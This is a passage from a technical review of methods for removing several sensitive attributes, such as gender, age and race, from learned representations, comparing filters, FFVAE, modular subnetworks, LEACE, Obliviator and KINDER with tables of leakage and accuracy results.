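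Their method adds a small network, called a filter, for each sensitive attribute. When user $u$ asks to drop a set of attributes $D$, the system passes the user's vector through the filter for each attribute in $D$ and averages the outputs:

$$Z_u(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D} f_i\big(\mathrm{Enc}(u)\big).$$

Each training step draws a new random set $D$, which includes each attribute with probability one half. Every attribute has its own adversary, and the encoder and filters minimise

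$$L_{\text{link}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in D}\log \mathrm{Adv}_i\big(Z_u(D)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Adv}_i$ is the probability that the adversary gives to the user's true value of attribute $i$. The adversaries get five updates for each update of the encoder and filters. After training, $k$ filters can serve every possible request.

Each adversary predicts a single attribute, so the target is marginal invariance to each attribute in $D$. Bose and Hamilton note that marginal invariance does not necessarily imply fairness for subgroups.

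Averaging also limits how selective the filters can be. Suppose they work perfectly for every request. The age filter's output then has the same mean in every age group, because it has to hide age when a user drops age alone. The average of the gender and age filters must also have the same mean in every age group, because it has to hide age when a user drops both. Rearranging the average gives

$$\mathbb E[f_{\text{gender}}\mid \text{age}]=2\,\mathbb E[Z(\{\text{gender},\text{age}\})\mid \text{age}]-\mathbb E[f_{\text{age}}\mid \text{age}].$$

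Neither term on the right depends on age, so the term on the left can't either. A user who asks to drop only gender therefore gets a representation from which no linear classifier can predict age. Nonlinear classifiers might still predict it, and imperfect filters give users more choice over which attributes to drop.

### What the filters achieved

The first realistic test used MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings from 6,040 users, with gender, age group and occupation as the sensitive attributes. Bose and Hamilton compared the filters with separate encoders, each trained to hide one attribute. The table shows how well newly trained probes predicted each attribute, measured by AUC for gender and by accuracy for the other two.

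| | No removal | Encoder that hides only this attribute | Filters | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Age group | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

The filters left slightly less leakage than the separate encoders, which Bose and Hamilton attribute to correlations among the three attributes. However, the results for age and occupation are hard to interpret because, with the filters, both probes did worse than always guessing the most common value. The probes had learned nothing that applied to new users, and a better probe might have found more leakage.

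The typical error in predicted ratings (the root mean square error) rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01, although Bose and Hamilton describe the loss of accuracy on their two social datasets as roughly 10%. The average difference between the ratings predicted for men and for women fell sharply.

In a second, partly artificial test, the sensitive attributes were closely tied to the task. The task was to fill in missing facts in Freebase, a database about people, places and other things. Bose and Hamilton treated the three most common type labels, such as "award nominee", as sensitive. Without removal, probes predicted these labels with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and the correct answer to a query ranked 285th on average. Separate encoders lowered the AUCs to 0.81 or 0.82 and worsened the average rank to 320. The filters lowered the AUCs to between 0.77 and 0.81 and worsened the average rank to 542. The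 flexible filters therefore lost much more accuracy than the separate encoders while removing only slightly more information about the labels.

The third dataset linked about 367,000 Reddit users to the communities where they had commented. Bose and Hamilton chose ten popular communities at random and treated having commented in each one as a sensitive attribute. On this dataset, the filters removed less sensitive information than the separate encoders did and predicted links slightly worse. Bose and Hamilton also held out 10% of the attribute combinations during training to test whether the filters could handle new requests. Leakage was only 0.025 higher in AUC on these combinations than on the others.

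They then increased the number of attributes. On held-out combinations, the average AUC of the probes was 0.569 with both 20 and 30 attributes, 0.556 with 40 and 0.519 with 50. A lower AUC may mean that the attributes were removed more thoroughly, or that the representations contain less information of any kind. One could tell which only from the accuracy of the link predictions.

The random sets used in training also differ from the sets users are likely to request. With 50 attributes, a typical set contains about 25 of them, and sets of only one or two almost never occur. Even with ten attributes, only about 1% of the sets contain exactly one. Bose and Hamilton say that a designer could draw the sets from another distribution, and that in a real service the sets would come from users' preferences.

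Those preferences may differ between groups. Bose and Hamilton worry that women might ask for fairness more often than men, which could create new inequalities. This difference could also reveal gender. If equal numbers of men and women use a service, and 30% of the women but 10% of the men ask it to drop gender, then 75% of the people with filtered representations are women. Anyone who can tell filtered representations from unfiltered ones could use this to guess gender, even if the filter works perfectly.

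### A code with entries that can be deleted

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces FFVAE, a model that puts the information about each attribute in a separate part of the representation so that a user can delete it. FFVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an input $x$ into a short, partly random code and to reconstruct $x$ from that code.

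FFVAE splits the code into two parts, $[z,b]$. The part $b$ has one entry $b_j$ for each sensitive attribute $S_j$, and $z$ holds everything else. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E[\log p(x\mid z,b)]+\alpha\,\mathbb E[\log p(S\mid b)]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,b\mid x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $q$ is the distribution of the codes. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards accurate prediction of each attribute from its own $b_j$. The third, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises dependence among $z$ and the entries of $b$. The last term keeps the codes close to a simple reference distribution.

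To drop one or more attributes, a user deletes the entry for each one or replaces it with random noise. The method needs the sensitive attributes of people in the training data, but not those of new people.

The third term gives FFVAE a stronger target than one adversary per attribute would. Suppose that $b_1$ and $b_2$ record gender and age band exactly, and $z$ records whether the two differ. Then $z$ is independent of each entry, but the three together are dependent, and the penalty is $\gamma$ times one bit. If the penalty is zero and the entries determine their attributes exactly, the representation that remains after deletion is independent of the deleted attributes jointly. Both conditions are necessary. If $b_1$ were pure noise, it would be independent of everything else, so the penalty could be zero even if $z$ contained the person's gender.

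### Why correlated attributes cannot have independent entries

When two attributes are correlated, their entries can't both predict them perfectly and be independent of each other. If $b_1$ determines $S_1$ and $b_2$ determines $S_2$, then the entries share at least as much information as the attributes do:

$$I(b_1;b_2)\ge I(S_1;S_2)>0.$$

Suppose two attributes are each evenly split and have matching values for 80% of people. The attributes share 0.28 bits of information, and any two entries that record them exactly must share that information too. The entries therefore can't be both fully accurate and fully independent.

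Suppose it keeps $b_1$ exact and makes $b_2$ independent of $b_1$. By the base-rate bound from the third section, a yes-or-no prediction of $S_2$ from $b_2$ can be right for at most 70% of people. A user who wants to drop $S_2$ deletes $b_2$, but the remaining $b_1$ predicts $S_2$ correctly for 80% of people, which is more than $b_2$ could. To remove $S_2$ completely, the user would have to delete $b_1$ as well.

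The first experiment avoided this conflict. Creager and colleagues modified a set of synthetic images of white shapes on a black background so that a shape's type correlated with its horizontal position. The task was to predict the position, and the sensitive attributes were type and size, which were unrelated to each other. They measured the gap in positive predictions between each group and everyone else.

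Deleting the entry for type from FFVAE's code removed almost the whole gap and lost very little accuracy. Three related autoencoders, which lacked either the term that ties entries to attributes or the term that separates them, reduced the gap by at most about 0.05. FFVAE also matched or beat them almost everywhere on groups that combined type and size. Raising $\alpha$ made it easier to predict the sensitive attribute from its own entry and harder to predict it from the rest of the code.

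Results were more mixed on real data. The task was to predict violent crime in the Communities and Crime dataset, which covers 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the share of residents who did not speak English well. These attributes were somewhat correlated. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other autoencoders at a given gap, but it did not beat them on every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues say that research on separating factors in this way offers little guidance for correlated attributes.

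They also tested FFVAE on the CelebA face photographs, where the task was to predict heavy makeup. The sensitive attributes were "Chubby", "Eyeglasses" and "Male", chosen because they were only weakly correlated with one another. The test covered each attribute and 12 groups defined by a pair of them. Neither FFVAE nor the one rival method was better overall. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate than the rival at every size of gap, but for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE found no setting with a small gap.

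In the CelebA test, the sensitive information seems to have been partly hidden rather than removed. Creager and colleagues trained the final classifiers on random samples of each photograph's code. When they used the average code instead, accuracy rose, but the gaps became much worse. Someone who could draw many samples for the same photograph could average out the noise and recover the hidden information.

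### Adding back the attributes a user wants to keep

Zhu and colleagues reverse the procedure for recommender systems. Their model starts from a neutral representation and adds information. One network produces this neutral vector, which should contain the user's tastes but none of the sensitive attributes. For each attribute, another network produces a vector that should contain all the information about that attribute and nothing else. The model takes the user's request as input and masks the vectors for the attributes to drop. A final network combines the remaining vectors with the neutral one.

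This design favours accuracy when attributes are correlated. If a user drops gender but keeps age, the age vector still includes everything age reveals about gender. Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier methods lost accuracy by deleting this overlap, and that keeping it does not reduce fairness. Their standard is counterfactual fairness, under which recommendations should stay the same if only the user's sensitive attributes were different. If the standard is instead that the representation must be independent of gender, the overlap counts as leakage.

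### Modules that switch on and off

Other researchers add removable parts to a language model, so that its owner can return to the original at any time. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, store the removal of each attribute as a set of changes to the model's weights. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, dropping gender and age means running the model with

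$$\theta+\delta_{\text{gender}}+\delta_{\text{age}}.$$

Each module is a set of weight changes, and its training loss has a term for the task, an adversarial term for the attribute and a penalty on the number of weights changed. For BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million weights, each module could change at most 1% of them. In one experiment the gender module needed only 0.01%, or roughly 11,000 weights.

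Kumar and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and insert small networks called adapters, one for the task and one for each attribute. A fusion layer computes a weighted average of the adapters' outputs. They train the adapters separately, then train the fusion layer to perform the task and remove all the chosen attributes. In their experiments, they trained separate versions to remove gender, age and both. Covering every combination of $k$ attributes would require $2^k-1$ fusion layers, or 1,023 for ten attributes, although each is much smaller than a full model.

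Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replace the switch with a dial. Their module multiplies each number in the representation by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g=1-\frac{\log_2(\omega+1)}{1+e^{v}}.$$

The module computes $v$ from the representation, and the user sets $\omega$. At $\omega=0$ every gate is fully open and the model is unchanged, while at $\omega=1$ the gates have their full effect. Training uses only these two settings, but leakage fell steadily as $\omega$ increased between them.

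A dial lets one trained model offer many compromises between accuracy and fairness. In a web search test, Masoudian and colleagues turned the dial all the way up, which raised a score for the gender neutrality of the results from 0.903 to 0.970 and lowered the standard measure of search quality from 0.234 to 0.168. An ordinary model trained for the same level of neutrality scored only 0.079 on search quality. When the researchers used the gates on classification tasks, however, lower leakage did not reliably reduce the gaps in true positive rates.

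Two dials were harder to control than one. Masoudian and colleagues trained gates for gender and age on the PAN16 tweets and multiplied the two gates. Changing one dial also changed the leakage of the other attribute. Leakage of both attributes was lowest with settings such as 1 for age and 0.1 for gender, rather than with both dials at the maximum of 1. Finding the best setting therefore requires searching over combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Masoudian and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

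### Mixing separately cleaned copies

A more recent method, from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, works on recommender systems that are already trained. For each attribute, it makes a copy of all the users' representations and adjusts the copy to lower its estimated mutual information with that attribute. It also limits how far the copy can move from the original, which protects the quality of the recommendations. To drop several attributes, it takes a weighted average of the copies:

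$$U^*=\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_kU_k .$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. LEGO sets them to minimise the sum of the estimated mutual information with each attribute, so it targets marginal rather than joint invariance. A new combination of attributes needs only new weights, unless one of the attributes has no copy yet. Dropping several attributes took almost no longer than dropping one, since the copies can be made in parallel.

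Averaging copies has the same weakness as averaging filters. With two attributes, the gender-free copy has equal means for men and women, but the occupation-free copy usually has different ones. No positive weights can cancel that difference, so averaging the copies only dilutes the gender information. Yu and colleagues measured this on MovieLens-1M with LightGCN, a common recommender. An attacker identified gender with 51.2% accuracy from the gender-free copy, 70.7% from the occupation-free copy and 55.1% from the average.

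The next table shows results when modules for two attributes operate together. The first three rows use the PAN16 tweets and BERT-Base, with mention detection as the task and age as the second attribute. In the last row, the second attribute is occupation. Leakage is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each group, so guessing scores 50% for gender, 20% for the five age groups and about 5% for the 21 occupations.

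| | Gender: nothing dropped | Gender: only gender dropped | Gender: both dropped | Second attribute: nothing dropped | Second attribute: only it dropped | Second attribute: both dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes, trained after the task | 70.4 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 53.6 | 31.7 | 32.0 |
| Weight changes, trained alongside the task | 70.4 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Adapters with a trained fusion layer | 70.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 42.9 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
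| LEGO | 71.3 | 51.2 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

The weight changes from Hauzenberger and colleagues barely interfered with each other, even though the two modules were trained separately. For modules trained after the task, task accuracy was 93.5% with no module, 93.7% with either one and 92.3% with both. A single module trained to remove both attributes did better, with 93.6% accuracy and 52.6% gender leakage, compared with 57.7% leakage for the two separate modules together. The adapters leaked the least, but their fusion layer was trained on the exact combination being tested. In all four rows, the researchers probed each attribute separately, so the results do not show how much the representations revealed about combinations of attributes.

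Letting users choose which attributes to drop is useful only if dropping one leaves the others available, but several modules also removed information about other attributes. With weight changes trained alongside the task, the gender module alone reduced age leakage from 53.6% to 32.2%, nearly as far as the age module did. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between gender and age. The correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the gender module trained on the same tweets after the task left age leakage at 45.4%. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the version meant to remove only gender cut age leakage from 42.9% to 28.1%. These side effects help users who want everything hidden, but they also remove age information that a user may have asked to keep.

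Yu and colleagues also tested LEGO on three attributes, adding age to gender and occupation. With a neural recommender on MovieLens-1M, average leakage fell from 51.3% to 41.6%, compared with 29.4% for guessing. With equal weights instead of tuned ones, leakage was 45.6%. The share of users whose next film appeared among the top ten recommendations stayed at 8.2%. Removing the attributes one after another with an earlier method left leakage at 42.2%, and training with one adversary per attribute left it at 44.3%.

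LEGO's main advantage in that comparison was therefore speed rather than much lower leakage. On a different recommender, adversarial training reduced leakage to 26.3%, which is below guessing, but halved the share of users whose next film appeared in the top ten recommendations. LEGO kept that share almost unchanged but left leakage at 39.6%.

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse LEGO can be than a method that adjusts all the copies and weights together. Both methods can leak, so this limit does not guarantee that the mixture protects every attribute, although they present it that way. For LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, they estimated the remaining mutual information, summed over the attributes, at 0.79 for LEGO and 0.75 for the other method.

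## How are several attributes erased from a representation that is already trained?

Retraining an encoder may be impossible because someone else owns it, or undesirable because other systems depend on it. Concept erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. Most methods find the directions that carry a sensitive attribute and use projection to remove the vectors' components along those directions.

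### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds these directions by training classifiers. A linear classifier reads a vector $x$ only through a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ therefore leaves that classifier with nothing to read:

$$x' = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

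The new vector lies in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero, but a second classifier can often still predict the attribute. Linear guardedness requires equal group means, and one projection equalises them only if the weight vector $w$ is parallel to the difference between the means. It usually isn't, so INLP trains another classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats. Each round removes a dimension, including any task information in it.

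Subramanian and colleagues extended INLP to several attributes by training several classifiers in each round and stacking their weights into one matrix. A vector on which every classifier's weighted sum is zero is also one that the stacked matrix sends to zero, so

$$N(W^1)\cap\dots\cap N(W^k)=N\!\begin{bmatrix}W^1\\ \vdots\\ W^k\end{bmatrix},$$

where $N$ stands for the nullspace. With four binary attributes, there are 4 classifiers if each attribute has its own, 16 if each intersectional group has its own, and 80 if groups may also leave attributes unspecified.

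Each row of the stacked matrix can remove one dimension, so the version with 80 groups removes 80 dimensions per round. At that rate, a 768-dimensional vector from BERT, a common language model, would have no dimensions left after ten rounds. In a hate speech test, this version's performance collapsed after four rounds.

To avoid this, Subramanian and colleagues removed only the principal component of the stacked weights, the direction along which they vary most. Each round then removes only one dimension, however many groups there are. This gave a much better tradeoff between performance and fairness on the development data.

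They compared this version of INLP with the constrained training described earlier, which limits how far each group's true positive rate can differ from the overall rate. The next table shows the fairest models that lost at most 10% of predictive performance during development. A violation is the distance in percentage points between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate. Violations are measured over all 80 groups for hate speech and all 8 for nurses and surgeons.

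| | Hate speech: F1 | Average violation | Largest violation | Nurse or surgeon: F1 | Average violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 80.6 | 10.2 | 33.8 | 95.5 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| INLP, marginal groups | 73.2 | 7.6 | 24.2 | 94.9 | 8.7 | 29.1 |
| INLP, intersectional groups | 73.6 | 6.4 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 9.0 | 31.3 |
| INLP, all groups | 73.7 | 5.4 | 19.9 | 90.4 | 8.8 | 22.4 |
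| Constrained, marginal groups | 72.4 | 3.1 | 27.4 | 94.0 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Constrained, intersectional groups | 74.6 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 90.8 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Constrained, all groups | 71.5 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 90.5 | 3.5 | 13.7 |

On hate speech, INLP became fairer on average as it accounted for more combinations, with almost no further loss in F1. Constrained training was fairer still on average. Subramanian and colleagues write that constraining all 80 groups gave the lowest average and maximum unfairness, but in their figures the marginal version has the lowest average.

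INLP hardly changed the average violation for nurses and surgeons. About 90% of the surgeons in these data are men and 87% of the nurses are women, so a direction that separates the genders also separates the professions. INLP selects directions without regard to the task, and applying it further greatly reduced predictive performance. Constrained training can keep gendered information that helps the task as long as the groups' true positive rates stay close.

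The averages can also hide harm to individual groups. When the permitted loss of performance on hate speech was 5% instead of 10%, the all-groups version of INLP lowered the average violation to 8.6 points but raised the largest violation from 33.8 to 45.3. All these figures measure gaps rather than leakage.

### Matching the group means in one step

*LEACE* replaces INLP's repeated classifiers with a formula. Let $X$ be the original representation, $S$ a vector that codes the sensitive attribute, and $\Sigma_{XS}$ the table of covariances between them. A linear map $P$, with or without an added constant, changes these covariances to

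$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX+b,\,S)=P\,\Sigma_{XS}.$$

Group means are equal exactly when the covariances are all zero, so the map guards $S$ if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XS}=0$. For a binary attribute, $\Sigma_{XS}$ is a multiple of the difference between the two group means, so $P$ has to remove that one direction.

Many maps satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least on average:

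$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb E[X]\big).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. $\Pi$ projects the whitened vector onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XS}$, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes the linear information about the attribute.

Whitening can let LEACE erase an attribute while changing the representation less than an ordinary perpendicular projection would. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each with variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.8, and only the first number's average differs between men and women. The perpendicular projection sets the first number to a constant, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from the second number, whose average is the same for men and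 women, so the mean squared change is only $1-0.8^2=0.36$.

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. One test in *LEACE* erased a word's part of speech, which had 18 categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17, the most that can be needed to make 18 group means equal.

On the biographies used to study occupation and gender, erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gender gap in true positive rates across professions fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 15.8 points, even though the refitted classifier still couldn't extract gender linearly from them.

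### How many directions several attributes take

The formula also allows $S$ to contain several attributes. If $S$ has one column for each of $k$ binary attributes, $\Sigma_{XS}$ has $k$ columns, so LEACE removes at most $k$ directions. This guards each attribute separately. An attribute such as age can stay in years, but the guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error.

To guard the combination, $S$ needs one column for each intersectional group, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The $2^k$ columns always sum to one, so their covariances with $X$ sum to zero and erasure removes at most $2^k-1$ directions. Equivalently, $S$ can contain the $k$ attributes and all their products. Stopping at products of two attributes is a compromise that guards every pair of attributes.

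| Binary attributes | Directions removed at most, each attribute separately | Every pair | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 63 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |

LEACE would remove at most 15 directions in total for the 80 groups that required 80 dimensions per round, because matching the means of the 16 intersectional groups also matches the means of the other groups.

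Joint erasure may also need far fewer directions than the maximum in the table. Suppose that being a woman shifts the average vector by $u$ and being over 60 shifts it by $v$, whatever the person's other attribute. The four intersectional means then differ only along $u$ and $v$, so removing the two attributes separately makes all four equal. A third direction is necessary only if the effect of age on the average vector differs between men and women. The means in the two-coin example differ only through this kind of interaction, so separate erasure removes nothing and joint erasure removes the only number in the representation.

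Rare groups are the main practical difficulty. The formula removes a direction completely, however small the difference in means along it. If a group has only three members in the data, their average will differ from everyone else's by chance, and LEACE will spend a whole direction on that accident. (TC-LEACE has the same problem with even smaller groups.)

### Whether the order matters

An alternative is to erase the attributes one after another. If every step is linear, a later step can't undo an earlier one. Suppose the first step produces vectors $Z_1$ whose mean is $m$ in every gender group, and the second step, which removes age, applies $Pz+b$. Then for every gender $s$

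$$\mathbb E[PZ_1+b\mid S_1=s]=P\,\mathbb E[Z_1\mid S_1=s]+b=Pm+b .$$

The result doesn't depend on $s$, so gender remains linearly guarded. The argument holds for any number of steps.

The second eraser must be fitted to the output of the first, though. If both are fitted to the original vectors and applied in turn, gender first, then gender stays erased but age may still be detectable. Erasing gender can change the direction in which the age groups differ, so the second step may delete the wrong direction. With LEACE, if the gender and age directions are 60 degrees apart after whitening, 43% of the difference between the age groups' means remains. *LEACE* warns of a similar problem when erasing one attribute from every layer of a network, and fits each layer's eraser only after applying those of the earlier layers.

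The order of LEACE steps makes no difference when each step is fitted to the output of the one before. In whitened coordinates, if age is erased second, that step removes whatever part of the age direction the first step left. Together, the two steps remove the same thing as a single step fitted to both attributes at once. The erasure is still only marginal, meaning that it applies to each attribute separately, because neither step is fitted to their combination.

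The proof doesn't hold for nonlinear steps, because the average of a nonlinear function depends on more than the average of its input. In the first section's example, where the representation is 0 for women and $\pm1$ for men, a later eraser that squares its input would expose gender.

A vector that is fully independent of one attribute stays independent of it after any later processing that uses only the vector. But an eraser that also uses people's labels for the next attribute can undo this independence. In the two-coin example, combining $Z$ with the age band recovers gender exactly. When erasers run one after another, even perfect ones that don't use those labels guarantee only independence from each attribute separately.

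### Obliviator and the cost of erasing nonlinear information

In March 2026 Akbari and colleagues proposed Obliviator, which tries to make the representation fully independent of an attribute. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This criterion first maps every vector to a very large set of nonlinear features, then compares the groups' averages there. For an attribute that divides people into groups with population shares $p_g$, it equals

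$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\sum_g p_g^2\,\lVert m_g-m\rVert^2,$$

where $m_g$ is the group's average feature vector and $m$ is the average for everyone. With suitable features, such as those of a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if all groups have the same distribution.

Earlier kernel methods also moved to a richer feature space, but they erased the attribute linearly there and released the result. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against attackers who are linear in that space, and an attacker can apply further nonlinear functions. Obliviator instead trains an encoder until the HSIC between its output and the attribute is close to zero.

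The method works in two-step rounds. The first step trains a new encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the sensitive attribute, while keeping the output dependent on the original representation, the previous round's representation and, if available, the task labels. The second step searches for functions of the output that are strongly related to the information to be kept and uncorrelated with features of the sensitive attribute. These functions become the input to the next round, so that the next encoder can preserve useful information more easily.

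Training probes after each round of erasure gives a curve of task accuracy against leakage. Akbari and colleagues plotted these curves for gender in the biographies and for race, inferred from dialect, in two collections of tweets. When they fine-tuned BERT on the task before erasure and gave the erasure methods task labels, the best rival methods left probes 12 to 14 points more accurate than guessing. Obliviator brought the probes close to guessing on all three datasets.

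In later measurements on ordinary BERT vectors, erasing gender also made profession much harder to predict. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports that profession accuracy was 80.5% without erasure. When Obliviator had lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, where guessing would give 53.7%, profession accuracy was about 61% if the eraser had used profession labels and about 56% if it hadn't.

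Akbari and colleagues found better tradeoff curves for newer language models and suggest that the tradeoff reflects what a model has learned rather than an unavoidable link in the world. This explanation can apply only to accuracy lost beyond the minimum set by base rates.

The same distinction applies to an experiment in which Akbari and colleagues made the data more unbalanced. In the 80% version, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. Erasure reduced accuracy more as the imbalance grew, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. But if the two moods are equally common, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% in the other dialect. Even with exact estimates of HSIC, no classifier could exceed 70% accuracy on data with the same imbalance if dialect had been perfectly erased from the representation it used.

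### Reconstructing everything except the attribute

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, keeps HSIC for erasure but replaces Obliviator's way of preserving information. An encoder compresses the original vector $X$ into $Z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the sensitive attribute $S$. The two train together to minimise

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert X-\mathrm{Dec}(Z,S)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S).$$

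Because the decoder receives the attribute for free, the encoder has no need to include it in $Z$. Only $Z$ is released. If $Z$ is independent of $S$, the information it keeps is

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid S)-H(X\mid Z,S).$$

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so $Z$ keeps $H(X\mid S)$, the most that any perfect eraser can keep.

The proof that such a $Z$ retains all the other content assumes that this content is independent of the attribute. This assumption fails for biographies, because profession is part of the content and is related to gender. The researchers simulated this problem by making one of three hidden numbers increasingly dependent on the attribute. As the dependence grew, that number became harder to recover from $Z$, while the other two survived almost intact and the attribute stayed hidden.

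The method did much better than Obliviator on the biographies, although it never used profession labels. The ranges given for Obliviator cover its versions with and without those labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
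| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Much of Obliviator's loss of accuracy was therefore avoidable. For every method, the researchers reported the best of five runs, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. Erasure was also incomplete. On the tweets, a statistical test with 1,000 people never detected dependence on race, but with 5,000 people it detected dependence in 10 to 13 of 20 trials.

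Both studies erase one attribute at a time. Either method could target a combination by using the intersectional group as $S$, but HSIC multiplies each group's contribution by the square of its population share. At the same distance from the overall average, a group with 1% of the population contributes 1/2,500 as much as a group with half of it, so training could leave rare groups fully recognisable at almost no penalty. Large batches are also necessary, because even among the 16,384 people the reconstruction method trains on at a time, a group with 0.1% of the population would have only about 16 members.

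### KINDER's group prototypes

KINDER, which Mogharabin and colleagues proposed in November 2026, was built with several attributes in mind. Its first step, lifting, turns each vector $z$ into $M$ new numbers of the form

$$\sqrt{2/M}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot z+b_j),$$

with random weights $\omega_j$ and shifts $b_j$. The averages of these numbers can reveal differences that the original averages miss. For the representation that is 0 for women and $\pm1$ for men, the average of $\cos(\omega z)$ is 1 among women and $\cos\omega$ among men.

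The second step computes a prototype for each group, which is the group's average lifted vector, and updates it during training. The groups can be intersectional. In the third step, KINDER finds the directions along which the prototypes differ and projects them out. With $G$ groups, there are at most $G-1$ such directions. The rest of the model receives the projected vector. KINDER doesn't need sensitive labels for new people.

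Prototypes can match the groups' averages (first order), their covariances as well (second order), and further statistics along random directions (higher orders). On tweets labelled by dialect, the first order removed 2.5% of the dependence between the representation and dialect, as measured by HSIC, while the first three orders together removed 57%.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Mogharabin and colleagues that KINDER's guarantee doesn't depend on the kind of attacker. They prove that the projection equalises the chosen statistics if the prototypes are exact and no direction is left out. To prove full independence, they also assume that matching the chosen statistics makes the entire distributions match, which they acknowledge is a much stronger condition. A separate theorem gives full independence if every group's vectors are linear transformations, plus constants,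 of a shared hidden vector. But that theorem applies to an ideal projection that removes every direction in which those transformations differ, rather than the projection KINDER estimates from prototypes. First-order KINDER only matches averages in the lifted space, so it is open to the objection that Akbari and colleagues raised against earlier kernel methods.

Estimation error adds to this. In the bound that Mogharabin and colleagues derive, the error shrinks as the square root of the smallest group's size grows, so one rare combination of attributes weakens the guarantee for every combination.

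### KINDER on several attributes

In their main test, Mogharabin and colleagues predicted deaths from MIMIC-IV hospital records, with gender, race and age as the sensitive attributes. Erasure methods that work on finished representations usually need a new final layer, or head, because the old one expects the original vectors. The researchers therefore gave the rival methods a linear head. They tested KINDER both with a linear head and inside the network during training, where the network's own head can adapt. They measured the fairness gap as the average difference between the best-off and worst-off intersectional groups in positive predictions, true positive rates, equalized odds and accuracy.

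| | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Gap, single run | Gap, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 91.9 | 39.9 | 46.6 | 70.8 |
| INLP, linear head | 79.5 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| LEACE, linear head | 78.3 | 42.6 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| KINDER, linear head | 80.6 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| KINDER, native head | 92.0 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 72.2 |

KINDER with the native head lost no accuracy, while every method with a linear head lost more than 11 points. Mogharabin and colleagues conclude that replacing the head can greatly reduce accuracy, which seems right. But accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 10.1% of the patients died, so predicting that everyone survives is right 89.9% of the time, more often than any of the linear heads. The linear heads' higher F1 scores suggest that they simply predict death more often.

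KINDER with the native head also looks best for intersectional groups in the single run, but the three-run averages reverse this. On average, its gap was slightly larger than with no erasure, while INLP, LEACE and KINDER with linear heads all had much smaller gaps. The new linear head, rather than the erasure, may therefore have reduced the gap. Training a linear head on unerased vectors would separate the two effects.

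The gap can move from 46.6 to 70.8 without any erasure, so it must depend on very few patients. The smallest combination of outcome and group appears to contain a single record, since the largest is 24,464 times its size and the whole dataset has 72,114 records. In a group with one death, the true positive rate is either 0% or 100%, and this rate is counted twice in the gap, so one changed prediction can move the gap by tens of points.

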